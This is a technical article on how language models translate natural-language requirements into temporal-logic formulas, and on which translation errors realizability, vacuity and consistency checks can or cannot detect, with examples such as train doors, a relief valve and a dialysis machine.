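Accuracy also depends heavily on the translator's stored examples. Andresel and colleagues tested LTLGuard on 36 difficult sentences, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. LTLGuard matched the experts' formula for 75% of the sentences, and for 50% after the researchers removed stored examples with the same structure as test sentences.

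### Errors in spacecraft requirements

Industrial requirements are longer and more deeply nested than most benchmark sentences. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems, averaging about 44 tokens each. GPT-4o translated 49 of them correctly when given only a short instruction. It identified 98.5% of the basic statements that the formulas needed, so it mostly had difficulty combining them.

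In one example, the output "will be set" to one of four navigation computations while the system is in a certain mode. The experts' formula uses the operator F to require that this happens eventually. GPT-4o left out the F, so its formula is too strict and requires the output to be set in the same step.

In another, the system must use a weighted average of two navigation modules unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Let dual mean that both modules are in use, average that the system uses the weighted average, and exit that either exception has occurred. The two formulas are then, in outline:

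- Reference: G(dual → (average U exit))
- GPT-4o: G((dual ∧ ¬exit) → average)

The reference formula implies GPT-4o's formula, but not the other way round, so GPT-4o's is too loose. The reference requires the system to keep using the average until an exception occurs, even if dual turns off in the meantime. GPT-4o's formula drops this requirement as soon as dual turns off.

The reference is questionable too, because U requires an exception to occur at some point. "Unless" doesn't imply that, so the weak until would be closer to the English. A translator that used the weak until would still have been marked wrong, so disagreement with a reference is not always a translation error.

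Ma and colleagues built Req2LTL, a system that makes these mistakes less likely. The language model breaks each sentence into a tree of conditions and time expressions, and fixed rules turn the tree into a formula. With GPT-4o, the system translated 99 of 112 requirements correctly. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to ambiguous or incomplete text. For example, one requirement called for an action "as soon as possible", which the model translated as "eventually" and the experts as "in the next step".

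### Nine errors in the controller's specification

The table shows which errors of this kind set off an alarm for the controller with the signals request, cancel and grant. Its correct specification has two guarantees, S1 = G(request → F grant) and S2 = G(cancel → ¬grant), and the assumption S3 = GF ¬cancel. Each row changes one guarantee and nothing else. The vacuity column gives the result of testing the two guarantees together for inherent vacuity, by comparing the traces they allow.

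| Translation | In place of | Possible slip | Realizability | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(request → F grant) | S1 | F instead of G | passes | passes |
| G(grant → F request) | S1 | implication reversed | passes | passes |
| GF grant | S1 | condition lost | passes | passes |
| G(cancel → grant) | S2 | "not" lost | passes | passes |
| nothing | S1 | sentence skipped | passes | passes |
| G(request ∧ F grant) | S1 | "and" instead of "if … then" | alarm | passes |
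| G(request → grant) | S1 | "eventually" lost | alarm | passes |
| G(cancel → ¬request) | S2 | wrong signal | alarm | passes |
| G ¬request | S2 | wrong signal and condition lost | alarm | alarm |

All the formulas are satisfiable and none is valid. The three formulas in each specification (two where S1 is missing) are also consistent with each other. Adding the requirement that a request occurs makes only the last row's specification inconsistent, because the requirement contradicts G ¬request.

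Several rows correspond to errors that researchers have observed. In one configuration, LTLGuard translated three of six sentences of the form "Every order is eventually shipped" into formulas like GF shipped, the error in the third row. It also translated "no request shall be granted" as G ¬request, the error in the last row. The seventh row has the same fault as GPT-4o's translation of "will be set".

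For each of the five specifications that pass, a controller can meet the wrong formulas:

- **F(request → F grant)** is equivalent to (G request) → F grant, the scope error described earlier. A controller can meet it by granting once, at the first step with cancel off, and ignoring every later request.
- **G(grant → F request)** allows a controller that never grants anything.
- **GF grant** requires grants to continue forever even if nobody asks for them. A controller can grant whenever cancel is off.
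- **G(cancel → grant)** allows a controller that grants at every step, including when cancel is on.
- **Without S1**, a controller can again refuse every request.

GF grant is stricter than S1, so any controller that meets the faulty specification while S3 holds also answers every request. Synthesis would therefore produce an acceptable controller, though perhaps a wasteful one, but a model checker would reject a sound controller that grants only on request. The other four errors can let a controller pass verification even though it does not do what its users need.

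### What the alarms have in common

Three of the four detected errors restrict an input. G(request ∧ F grant) requires a request at every step, G(cancel → ¬request) forbids a request during a cancellation, and G ¬request forbids requests altogether. No controller can enforce any of these, so the realizability check fails.

G ¬request also leaves S1 with nothing to do, which sets off the vacuity alarm.

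The realizability check detects G(request → grant) only because that formula conflicts with S2 when request and cancel are on at the same time. Without S2, the controller could satisfy the faulty formula by granting at every step. A second translation error can also keep the check from detecting the first. If S2 were mistranslated as G(cancel → grant), neither guarantee would ever forbid a grant, so granting at every step would satisfy both.

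All four realizability alarms disappear if the translator also lists request as an output, because the controller can then choose requests that satisfy the formulas. Only the vacuity alarm in the last row remains.

LTLGuard's tests contain two other errors that the checks would find. One configuration translated "No request remains ungranted" as G(request → FG granted), which requires every request to lead eventually to a grant that stays on forever. With S2 in the specification, the environment can prevent this by making a request and then turning cancel on again and again, so the specification is unrealizable. Another configuration translated "No message is left undelivered" as G(X d → F d), where d presumably stands for "delivered". If d is true in the next step, it is true eventually, so the formula is valid and a validity check would report it.

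Some additional tests detect more of the nine errors. Ehlers and Raman's test for unnecessary assumptions flags the specification if the translator reverses the implication in S1, drops the "not" in S2 or omits S1. It does not flag the correct specification, which needs S3.

The synthesis version of the vacuity check gives the same three alarms if a tool applies it to the whole implication from S3 to the guarantees, because S3 then doesn't affect which controllers the specification permits. Such an alarm is weaker evidence of a translation error than an unrealizable specification is, since people may write down true facts about the environment that the controller doesn't need.

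If GF grant replaces S1, no formula mentions request any more, and a list of unused inputs would show this. F(request → F grant) passes even these tests, because it mentions both signals, the controller needs S3 to meet it, and a controller that never grants would fail. Yet it allows almost everything S1 was supposed to rule out.

The table is an illustration and does not give a detection rate. The nine errors were chosen to show different outcomes, and real translators don't make them equally often. The results also depend on the other formulas in the specification, as the example with S2 shows.

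### What is known about detection rates

No published study seems to report what share of a translator's wrong temporal formulas these checks detect. Measuring this would require complete specifications, each with known correct translations and a list of inputs and outputs. Researchers would run every check on the translator's formulas and count how many wrong and how many correct translations raise an alarm. Testing sentences separately would not be enough, because many errors, such as G(request → grant), can be detected only in combination with another requirement.

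Studies in neighbouring fields give some indication of how often formal specifications are empty or trivial. In *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote 100 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. A model checker then tested them against properties named in a reference file. Only 30 of the 300 passed, and the others often failed because the models had chosen different names from the ones in the file.

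Of the 30 specifications that the model checker accepted, nine described a system that never leaves its initial state. Another nine passed only a test of the types of values that variables can take. The remaining 12 had real behaviour and satisfied a property about it. A check for trivial specifications would therefore have flagged 18 of the 30.

Bisharat and colleagues also report a stricter test, which only 5 of 18 passes survived. The test replaces the property with the constant true and counts the original pass as meaningful if the new run fails. This figure is hard to interpret because no run can violate a property that is always true, so a failure presumably means that the specification also used the property elsewhere.

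*Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 specifications for Java programs that a verifier had accepted and found that 25.7% had no content. Many others were true of correct runs but also accepted wrong outputs, so a check for empty specifications would have missed them.

Outright contradictions seem to be less common. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that only a small fraction of the specifications language models wrote for a program verifier were logically inconsistent. If the same is true of temporal formulas, a consistency check will seldom flag a contradiction in a single translation.

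These figures show how many specifications had a certain defect, but not how many wrong specifications lacked it, so none of them is a detection rate for translation errors.

### Planted faults in medical-device requirements

The closest result to a detection rate comes from a study of requirements for a dialysis machine. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 64 safety requirements into logical formulas about truth values and numbers. Their system, VERIMED, then checked the formulas with a solver.

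The formulas have no temporal operators. A requirement such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" becomes a condition on the machine's current state. Confusing G with F is therefore impossible, and there is no realizability check. The other checks have close counterparts:

| Check | Result for the original requirements |
|---|---|
| Are all the formulas consistent? | yes |
| Can the condition of each "if … then" requirement occur? | yes, for all 39 |
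| Can each requirement be violated? | yes, for all 64 |
| Do the other formulas already imply a requirement? | yes, for 2 of 64 |

The two redundancy alarms resemble the last row of the controller table. One requirement was that the machine stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the venous pressure falls below a limit. Another was that the pressure always be at least 22.5 mmHg away from that limit. With both formulas in the set, the pressure can never fall below the limit, so the first requirement has no effect.

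The machine measures the patient's blood pressure but cannot directly control it, so the second requirement was more likely a rule for setting the limit than a guarantee about the pressure itself. If so, its formula wrongly restricts an input, and the alarm rule never takes effect. Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review the requirements, without assuming that either one is wrong.

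The researchers then ran two experiments with planted faults. In the first, they made 256 altered versions of the requirements, with four kinds of fault based on reports of real incidents with dialysis machines. In the second, they rewrote each of the 64 English requirements to contain a plausible fault, such as a changed threshold or a wrong action. They had the model translate the faulty text and replaced the old formula with the new one.

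| Experiment | Faults | Found by comparison with the original formula | Found by the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered requirements | 256 | 249 | not reported |
| Faulty English, translated again | 64 | 63 | 0 |

The high figures come from comparing each faulty formula with the original. The solver reports a fault if it finds a state that one formula allows and the other forbids. An engineer with a new translation has no such original, and would first need to get a correct formula from somewhere else to use this method.

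The consistency check can run without an original to compare against, but it found none of the 64 faults. One faulty requirement specified the opposite of the correct action when the dialysis fluid was too cold, but it did not contradict any of the other 63 requirements. G(cancel → grant) is the same kind of error, since it also reverses a safety rule without causing a contradiction.

Zero detections in 64 cases is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 6%. But the researchers wrote the faults by hand, and a language model's errors might conflict with other requirements more or less often. They also don't report whether the vacuity and redundancy checks would have flagged any of the faulty versions. The result also doesn't apply to the realizability check, which found four of the nine errors in the controller example.

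Planted faults can also test whether a specification rejects faulty designs. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns against taking a good score on such a test as proof that the specification is correct. A specification can reject many faulty designs and still misstate the intended meaning, because neither the design nor its altered versions provide an independent record of that meaning.

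### Indirect signs of a faithful translation

Hall and Eiers also tried other signals that don't require a known correct formula for comparison. In a *round-trip* test, the model translated its formulas into English and then back into formulas. For the dialysis machine, all 64 new formulas were equivalent to the originals. For a pump that delivers pain medication, 135 of 144 were equivalent at first, and after one round of repairs, all 144 were.

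This shows that the model can describe its formulas accurately, but the test starts from the formula, not the engineer's text. If a translator had written F(request → F grant) for S1, an accurate description of it would lead back to the same wrong formula. The test would reveal the error only if someone compared the description with the original requirement.

Another signal is a difference between repeated translations. The researchers had the model translate each dialysis requirement five times and used a solver to check whether the results were equivalent. The translations were not all equivalent for 12 of the 64 requirements. In one case, separate rules covered flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, and the translations differed on which rule applied at exactly 200. After the model rewrote the 12 requirements using such examples, all five translations of each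 were equivalent.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since a model can make the same mistake every time. It can also settle on a reading the authors didn't intend, so someone still has to approve the rewritten text.

The researchers also asked the model 65 questions about what the machine must do in particular situations, and checked its answers against the formulas. Without feedback, 55.4% of the final answers followed from the formulas. This rose to 80.0% when the model was told which requirements it had violated, and to 98.5% when it also received a counterexample. An answer that follows from a wrong formula still counts as correct in these figures.

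## Why a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning passes

Five of the nine faulty specifications for the controller passed both the realizability and the vacuity check. A faster or more thorough solver would have passed them too, because a correct translation has to match the intended meaning, and no sanity check takes that meaning as input.

### One formula, two engineers

When Andresel and colleagues gave LTLGuard the sentence "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", it returned F safe, which requires a safe state at least once. The expected formula was GF safe, which requires the system to keep returning to a safe state. An engineer could want either, since a shutdown procedure has to reach a safe state once, whereas a robot arm may have to return to one after every job.

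Suppose one engineer is thinking of the shutdown procedure and another of the robot arm, and the translator returns F safe to both. No sanity check can tell that the formula is right for the shutdown procedure and wrong for the robot arm:

1. A sanity check receives the formula, any other formulas in the specification and perhaps the split into inputs and outputs. It does not receive the intended meaning.
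2. All of this can be identical for the two engineers, so the check returns the same verdict to both.
3. If it accepts F safe, it misses the error for the robot arm. If it rejects F safe, it raises a false alarm for the shutdown procedure.

A partly random check would do no better, because it would be equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases.

Any formula could be a wrong translation, because an author could always have meant something else. A check that catches every wrong translation must therefore reject every formula, which makes it useless.

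Practical checks reject only formulas that almost nobody could want. For example, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator that uses a solver to find formulas true of every trace or of none, on the grounds that these typically result from a failed translation. A tool could also warn about formulas that people seldom want, such as F(request → F grant). This would catch more errors but occasionally raise a false alarm. It would still miss F safe when that formula is a mistranslation, because plenty of people do want it.

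Researchers working on program specifications have reached the same conclusion. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, note that software can test whether two formulas are equivalent, but not whether a formula matches the intended behaviour, which only the user knows. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, likewise treats the user as the only authority on whether a specification is correct. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) calls this a property of the problem, not a design choice.

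### Errors that no further formula can expose

F safe might pass by itself but conflict with other formulas in a large specification. For some errors, though, adding correct requirements won't expose the mistake if the translator repeats it in them. If the translator swaps two inputs or two outputs throughout the specification, or reads one signal as its opposite everywhere, the result gets the same verdict as the correct specification on satisfiability, validity, realizability and inherent vacuity.

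To prove this, let φ be the correct specification and h the change. Then h(φ) is φ with every *a* and *b* swapped, or with every *a* replaced by ¬*a*. For a trace t, h(t) is t with the values of *a* and *b* swapped, or the value of *a* flipped, at every step. Applying h to a trace twice gives back the original trace.

The proof relies on the fact that a trace t satisfies φ exactly when h(t) satisfies h(φ). When φ is a single signal, this follows from the definition of h. It extends to formulas of any length because the connectives and temporal operators depend only on the steps at which their parts are true, and h doesn't change the order of the steps.

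h therefore preserves satisfiability and validity. If some trace t satisfies φ, then h(t) satisfies h(φ). If every trace satisfies φ, then every trace satisfies h(φ), because every trace is h(t) for some t. The converses also hold, because applying h twice returns the original trace or formula.

For realizability, we need to turn a controller for φ into one for h(φ). Let σ be a winning strategy for φ, written as a function of the inputs so far, as in *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023). The strategy for h(φ) is

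σ′(x₀ … xₖ) = h(σ(h(x₀) … h(xₖ)))

where x₀ … xₖ are the inputs up to step k. The new controller contains the old one and does three things at each step:

1. It applies h to the inputs that arrive.
2. It passes the result to the old controller.
3. It applies h to the old controller's outputs and sends them out.

The old controller's inputs and outputs form a trace that satisfies φ, because σ wins whatever inputs it receives. Applying h to that trace gives the actual trace, which therefore satisfies h(φ). The same construction turns a strategy for h(φ) into one for φ. The construction adds no delay, so it works for both Mealy and Moore machines.

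In hardware, this means crossing two wires or adding an inverter (a component that swaps on and off) at the edge of the controller. *GNN-NPN* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how chip designers use a related fact. If two logical functions differ only in the order of their inputs and in whether each input or the output is negated, designers can use one circuit for both by reordering its wires and adding or removing inverters. Design tools therefore need to optimize only one function from each such family.

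The exchange must not swap an input with an output. A controller can guarantee GF grant, where grant is an output, but exchanging grant with the input request gives GF request, which no controller can guarantee.

Inherent vacuity remains. If φ ≡ ∀x.φ[ψ←x] for some part ψ, applying h to both sides gives

h(φ) ≡ ∀x.h(φ)[h(ψ)←x]

so if ψ makes no difference in φ, h(ψ) makes no difference in h(φ), and the converse holds too. The altered formula has to keep double negations such as ¬¬*a* as they stand, because vacuity depends on the parts a formula is written with. For the synthesis version of the check, the same argument works with controllers in place of traces.

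Software developers already make use of this symmetry. Spot's *ltlfilt*, a command-line tool for LTL formulas, can rename signals and simple combinations of them in order to remove near-duplicates from collections of test formulas. In the tool's documentation, 29 formulas from an industrial project shrink to 9 patterns. Two of the originals are

```
G (hfe_rdy -> F !hfe_req)
G (lup_sr_valid -> F lup_sr_clean)
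```

and both become G(a ∨ F b). In one case b stands for a signal being off and in the other for a signal being on, so the pattern preserves neither the names nor that difference.

### Train doors and a relief valve

Consider a controller for the doors of a train. The inputs platformL and platformR are on when there is a platform on the left or right, and the outputs openL and openR open the doors on that side. The doors should open only at a platform, and each platform should get open doors:

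- G(openL → platformL)
- G(platformL → F openL)
- G(openR → platformR)
- G(platformR → F openR)

A controller can meet all four formulas by opening the doors on exactly the sides that have a platform. If the translator swaps openL and openR in every formula, the construction in the proof gives the same controller with its two outputs swapped.

| Platform | Doors that open under the correct formulas | Doors that open after the exchange |
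|---|---|---|
| left only | left | right |
| right only | right | left |
| none | none | none |

All the checks return the same verdicts as before, but the doors now open onto the track.

The other example is a relief valve on a pressure tank. When the pressure is high, the valve must eventually open. While someone is servicing it, it must stay closed, and the designers assume that servicing is off again and again:

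- G(high → F open)
- G(service → ¬open)
- GF ¬service, as the assumption

These are S1, S2 and S3 with new signal names, so they pass the same checks. Now suppose the translator assumes the signal open is on when the valve is closed. It writes G(high → F ¬open) and G(service → open), and the checks pass again. One controller that meets these formulas keeps the valve shut at any pressure unless someone is servicing it, and opens it as soon as a technician starts work.

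### Errors in only some of the formulas

An error that affects only some formulas breaks the symmetry, so a check may detect it. Suppose the translator swaps the door signals in only one rule, so that G(openL → platformL) becomes G(openR → platformL). The right-hand doors may now open only if there are platforms on both sides. If the train stops at a platform on the right and never at one on the left, the controller cannot meet the specification, so the realizability check raises an alarm.

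There are 14 ways to make the exchange in some but not all of the four formulas, and 12 of them make the specification unrealizable. In the other two, both rules that restrict opening apply to the doors on one side, and both rules that require opening apply to the doors on the other. A controller can then open the unrestricted doors at any time, even between stations.

The same can happen inside a single formula. Fisman and colleagues give an example of this kind, shown here with different signals:

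(manual → (report ∧ log)) ∧ (¬manual → (report ∧ alarm))

If the writer drops the negation, both halves apply to manual mode, so the second "report" adds nothing, which a vacuity check can flag. If the writer instead swaps manual and automatic mode, the negation moves to the other half and the check passes.

Partial errors can also go undetected. If the translator misreads the valve signal only in the servicing rule, that rule becomes G(service → open). This is the same error as G(cancel → grant), and a controller can still meet both guarantees by leaving the valve open all the time.

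Making a translator more consistent may make some of its errors harder to detect. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a list of signals in advance, which should prevent many mistakes. But a wrong entry in that list would affect every formula in the same way, and the checks would return the same results as for a correct specification.

### Overlapping requirements and repeated misreadings

Overlapping requirements make a specification easier to check. Real specifications mention the same signals many times, so a wrong formula will often conflict with a correct one, as the door example suggests. But a solver can detect only conflicts among the formulas, and there may be none if the translator mistranslates every relevant sentence in the same way.

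Language models repeat their mistakes. LTLGuard, for example, turned three different sentences into formulas of the form GF shipped. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. Newcomb and Ochoa trace most of the failures on the manual-override requirement to models from several companies reversing "if … then".

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied this effect on a larger scale. In one of its data sets, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. The researchers found substantial agreement when both models were wrong, and more when the models were accurate overall. Better translators may therefore make fewer errors but share more of those that remain.

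A majority vote can also choose the wrong meaning if the model repeats the same mistake. Dai and colleagues had a model write 30 specifications for a small program that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is no such place. Only five were correct. Eight shared the same wrong meaning, which allowed −1 for every list. That meaning was the most frequent, so it would have won the vote.

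Comparing several translations adds information that a solver lacks, because the model translates the English again each time. To make the translations more independent, Dai and colleagues construct two artificial logical languages for each task. The same specification has a differently shaped formula in each language, so the model can't just reuse the structure of its first attempt. Their system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

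They tested this on two sets of programming tasks, with first-order logic instead of temporal logic.

| Measure | Ordinary method | Two artificial languages |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of wrong specifications with the same meaning, HumanEval+ | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| Pairs of wrong specifications with the same meaning, LiveCodeBench | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Accepted specifications that passed the tests for correctness, range over six settings | 28–70% | 50–81% |

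In the first two rows, the ordinary method is to write both specifications in the same standard language, and in the last row it is majority voting. The new method made shared errors less common and the accepted specifications more reliable, but in each setting at least 19% of the specifications it accepted still failed the tests.

### What a design or a signal name can add

A design connects signals to something physical, so if the doors of an existing train work properly, a model checker will reject the formulas with swapped signals and return a counterexample. This is an advantage of checking against a design, though engineers still have to work out whether the formula or the design is wrong.

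Checking a formula against a design can expose an error only if the design doesn't contain the same error. A synthesis tool builds its design from the formulas, so the exchanged door signals end up in the controller. If the same language model writes both the design and the formulas, it may misread the requirement in both. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) raises a similar concern that specifications extracted from existing programs would reflect code that may be faulty.

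A reference specification can be wrong too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI agents audited 161 reference specifications from a benchmark for verified programs and flagged 80 as faulty, including 21 based on a misreading of the English description. The agents may have been wrong about some of these. But if a reference contains an error, proving a translation equivalent to it only shows that the translation contains the same error.

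An engineer who reads G(openR → platformL) would probably notice the mistake at once from the signal names, but a solver ignores names. Brunello and colleagues point out that renaming every symbol in a formula leaves it logically identical, so names are only hints about meaning. Newcomb and Ochoa found that models sometimes define separate signals for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful", and a solver may then set both to true at once.

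A language model can read the names, and a current one would probably detect the exchanged doors. It is therefore worth asking one to review the formulas, but its answer is not a proof and may repeat the translator's misreading. Brunello and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between solvers, which give rigorous but partial feedback, and language models, which can consider the whole meaning but give no formal guarantee.

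Names do not always make a formula's meaning clear. The formula G(high → F ¬open) is wrong if the signal open is on when the valve is open, but correct if the manufacturer used that name for a signal that is on when the valve is closed. Brunello and colleagues therefore argue that a formula can be judged only together with a statement of what each symbol means. Even with clear names, a reader of F safe cannot tell whether the engineer had the shutdown procedure or the robot arm in mind.

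### A wrong formula, an ambiguous sentence or a wrong requirement

The translator isn't always to blame when a formula differs from the intended meaning. Suppose an engineer wants the system to keep returning to a safe state. The correct formula is GF safe, but the engineer receives F safe. This could happen in three ways.

| What went wrong | The engineer's sentence | Would comparing the formula with the sentence reveal it? |
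|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | "The system shall return to a safe state again and again." | Yes |
| Ambiguous sentence | "The system shall eventually reach a safe state." | Only that another reading is possible |
| Wrong requirement | "The system shall reach a safe state at least once." | No, because they match |

A sanity check receives F safe in all three cases, so its verdict is the same.

Ambiguity accounts for a noticeable share of apparent translation errors. LTLGuard got 18 formulas wrong when it translated 36 difficult sentences without similar stored examples. Andresel and colleagues judged five of those 18 to be plausible alternatives. One ambiguous sentence was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", which could refer to times when neither a nor b holds or to times when at least one does not. LTLGuard's choice depended on whether its stored examples included a similar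 sentence, and changing the formula stored with that example changed the output.

Ordinary requests can also be ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops any number that occurred twice.

Disagreement between translations can reveal a question that the task description leaves open, but it can't answer it. One of Dai and colleagues' tasks was to decide whether the second of two words, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside the first. The description didn't say what should happen if the second word is empty. In one artificial language, eight of the model's ten specifications required the answer "false", and in the other, all ten required "true". Only the task's author could say which answer was right.

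If a requirement is wrong, even a perfect translator will reproduce the mistake. For example, the specification for the Lego forklift lacked the rule that the robot must not lift again when loaded. If the written requirements also lacked that rule, comparing the formulas with them could not have revealed the omission.

### What a pass establishes

A pass still proves some properties of the formulas, regardless of their intended meaning. A formula that is satisfiable but not valid allows some traces and excludes others. If a specification is realizable, some controller can meet it under the given split into inputs and outputs. If it is not inherently vacuous, no tested part can be replaced by an arbitrary value without changing the meaning. These results rule out translations that would make a later proof or synthesis run pointless.

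A pass should increase confidence in a translation more when the checks detect a larger share of the translator's errors. Suppose 25 of 100 formulas are wrong, roughly the rate in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, and the checks never flag a correct one. If the checks detect one wrong formula in five, 95 formulas pass and 20 of these are wrong, so the error rate falls only to 21%. If they detect four in five, 80 pass and 5 of these are wrong, which is about 6%. A pass is therefore stronger evidence of a correct translation when the translator's mistakes tend to produce conflicts than when it misreads a signal the same way throughout.

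## What happens when alarms are fed back to the model

Many translation systems return alarms to the language model, whether or not they also show them to an engineer. When a check fails, a program puts the diagnosis into a new prompt, the model rewrites the formula, and the check runs again. The loop ends when the check passes or after a fixed number of attempts. The diagnosis may be a parser's error message, an unsatisfiable core, a counterstrategy or a model checker's counterexample.

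The prompt sent after an alarm can include the English requirement, which the check doesn't receive, so the model has a chance to correct a misreading. But the loop stops as soon as a formula passes the check, even if it is wrong.

### Three repairs that pass the same check

Consider again G(request → grant), the translation of S1 that loses the "eventually". Together with S2, G(cancel → ¬grant), it is unrealizable even under the assumption S3 that cancel is off again and again. The core contains both guarantees, and the counterstrategy is to turn request and cancel on together. The model could respond in at least three ways:

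| Repair | How a controller can meet the result | What the result permits |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the faulty formula to G(request → F grant) | Grant whenever cancel is off | What the designers wanted |
| Add the assumption G ¬(request ∧ cancel) | Grant every request at once | Any behaviour after a request and a cancellation coincide |
| Delete S2 | Grant at every step | Grants while cancel is on |

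Weakening the formula is the correct repair because it restores the meaning of the sentence. All three repairs pass the realizability check, so the check can't rank them.

The diagnosis may even lead the model to a wrong repair. The counterstrategy describes a combination of inputs, and the model can easily defeat it by assuming that the combination never occurs. The core lists S2 beside the faulty formula, so the model may change S2 instead.

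Ehlers and Raman's test for unnecessary assumptions would raise an alarm after either wrong repair, because the specification is then realizable without S3, whereas the correct repair needs S3. But if that alarm also went back to the model, the model could silence it by deleting S3.

### Keeping repairs small

One way to choose among repairs is to prefer those that change the specification least. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) develops this idea for GR(1) specifications, without using a language model. It starts from a realizable specification and a trace, observed while the system runs, that violates the specification's assumptions. A program must weaken the assumptions enough to allow that trace. If no controller can meet the guarantees under the weaker assumptions, the program must weaken the guarantees too.

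One of their examples closely resembles the controller with request, cancel and grant. An arbiter gives two devices access to a shared bus and must not grant access while the bus is locked. The designers assumed that the bus is never locked, but it can be. An earlier automatic method repaired this specification by dropping both the assumption and the rule against granting while locked, which corresponds to deleting S2. Weakening the assumption to "the bus is unlocked infinitely often", the counterpart of S3, would have kept every guarantee.

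Georgescu and colleagues compare repairs by implication:

- If two repairs have equivalent assumptions, the one with the stronger guarantees is better.
- If they have equivalent guarantees, the one with the stronger assumptions is better, because it departs less from the original.
- If neither set of guarantees implies the other, neither repair is better, and a person has to choose.

The rule about assumptions is unusual because other researchers generally prefer the weakest assumptions that suffice, which let the controller work in more environments. Georgescu and colleagues argue that a single unexpected trace is too little evidence for a large change, and that a premature choice may force the system to give up guarantees later.

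These rules eliminate only one of the three repairs above, deleting S2. A smaller change is enough, because S2 can become G((cancel ∧ ¬request) → ¬grant), which still forbids grants during a cancellation unless there is a request. This repair is also wrong, but the rules don't rank it below the correct one because neither repair's guarantees imply the other's. It still requires an immediate grant, which the correct repair doesn't, but it allows some grants during a cancellation, which the correct repair forbids.

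In this framework, assumptions may only become weaker, so a repair cannot add the assumption that request and cancel never coincide. A translation loop could likewise forbid the model to add assumptions. This would block a common way of silencing the alarm, but it would also stop the model from adding S3 if the translator had left it out.

A mine pump shows why some choices need a person. The pump must run when the water is high and stop when there is methane, and the designers assumed that the two never occur together. If they do, the requirements conflict. One repair is to run the pump at high water only if there is no methane, and another is to stop it for methane only if the water is low. Both changes are small and neither is logically better, but someone who knows that methane explodes would choose the first.

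The example also illustrates how little realizability narrows the choice. The specification has only three signals, yet the search found 3,762 realizable repairs with 1,218 different meanings. The preference rules reduced these to 17, which the program then merged into one.

Georgescu and colleagues can treat closeness to the original as a virtue because people wrote the original and meant it. In translation, the original is only the translator's first attempt, which may not express what anyone meant, and making the smallest change to a wrong specification preserves every error that didn't cause the alarm.

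### Feedback from parsers and solvers

The simplest feedback loops return syntax errors to the model. Andresel and colleagues measured the effect by switching parts of LTLGuard on and off for 70 sentences and four small models. With constrained decoding and the grammar in the prompt, 15.7% of Mistral-7B's formulas parsed and 5.7% had the expected meaning. Adding parser feedback raised these figures to 42.8% and 7.1%, so 19 more formulas parsed but only one more was correct. Adding retrieved examples instead of feedback raised the original figures to 87.1% and 38.5%.

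The other models show a similar pattern. The table gives the share of formulas with the expected meaning:

| Model | Grammar and constrained decoding | Plus parser feedback | Plus retrieved examples | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0% | 52.8% | 75.7% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.1% | 28.5% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7% | 7.1% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini-4B | 15.7% | 13.0% | 60.0% | 35.7% |

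This is to be expected, because a parser's message concerns the form of the string, while an example shows how a similar sentence translates. For models that already had examples, adding feedback never made the meaning more accurate, and Phi-3's accuracy fell sharply when feedback was added. Feedback can't be the whole cause of that drop, because Phi-3 reached 64.2% with examples and feedback once the researchers removed the grammar from the prompt.

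None of these figures concerns consistency alarms. LTLGuard also returns unsatisfiable cores to the model, but the paper reports no experiment on whether this improves the model's formulas.

CoT-TL (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), a translator for robot and drone instructions, feeds errors from the LTL library Spot back to the model. The paper states that a formula is acceptable if and only if its negation is unsatisfiable. That is the definition of a valid formula, so taken literally, the criterion would reject "go to the purple room, then to the red room" and any other instruction that rules out some behavior.

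Their algorithm instead passes the formula to Spot and, if Spot returns an error, adds the error message to the prompt and asks the model again, up to five times. Once it has three formulas without errors, it takes a majority vote. As written, this tests neither validity nor satisfiability, since Spot can build an automaton for a contradictory formula without returning an error.

With GPT-4, the check improved accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points on three sets of instructions. Manas and colleagues explain that most wrong formulas cause no error. In one case, the correct formula had the form F green ∧ G ¬yellow, which requires a visit to the green room and forbids the yellow room throughout. The model wrote F(green ∧ G ¬yellow), which allows visits to the yellow room beforehand.

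*NeuroNL2LTL* describes a system that tests for satisfiability and validity. About one output in ten failed to parse or failed one of these tests, and a repair module then tried to fix it with small edits. The module uses fixed rules and a separate neural network instead of prompting the language model again, but the stopping condition is the same.

Of the outputs that needed repair, 87.3% ended up passing. Only 18.4% of the repaired formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with 29.1% of the formulas that needed no repair. The paper attributes this gap to harder source sentences. The repairs are still worth having, because the system would otherwise return nothing for those sentences. But a tool should mark repaired formulas, since an engineer has more reason to doubt them than formulas that passed the first time.

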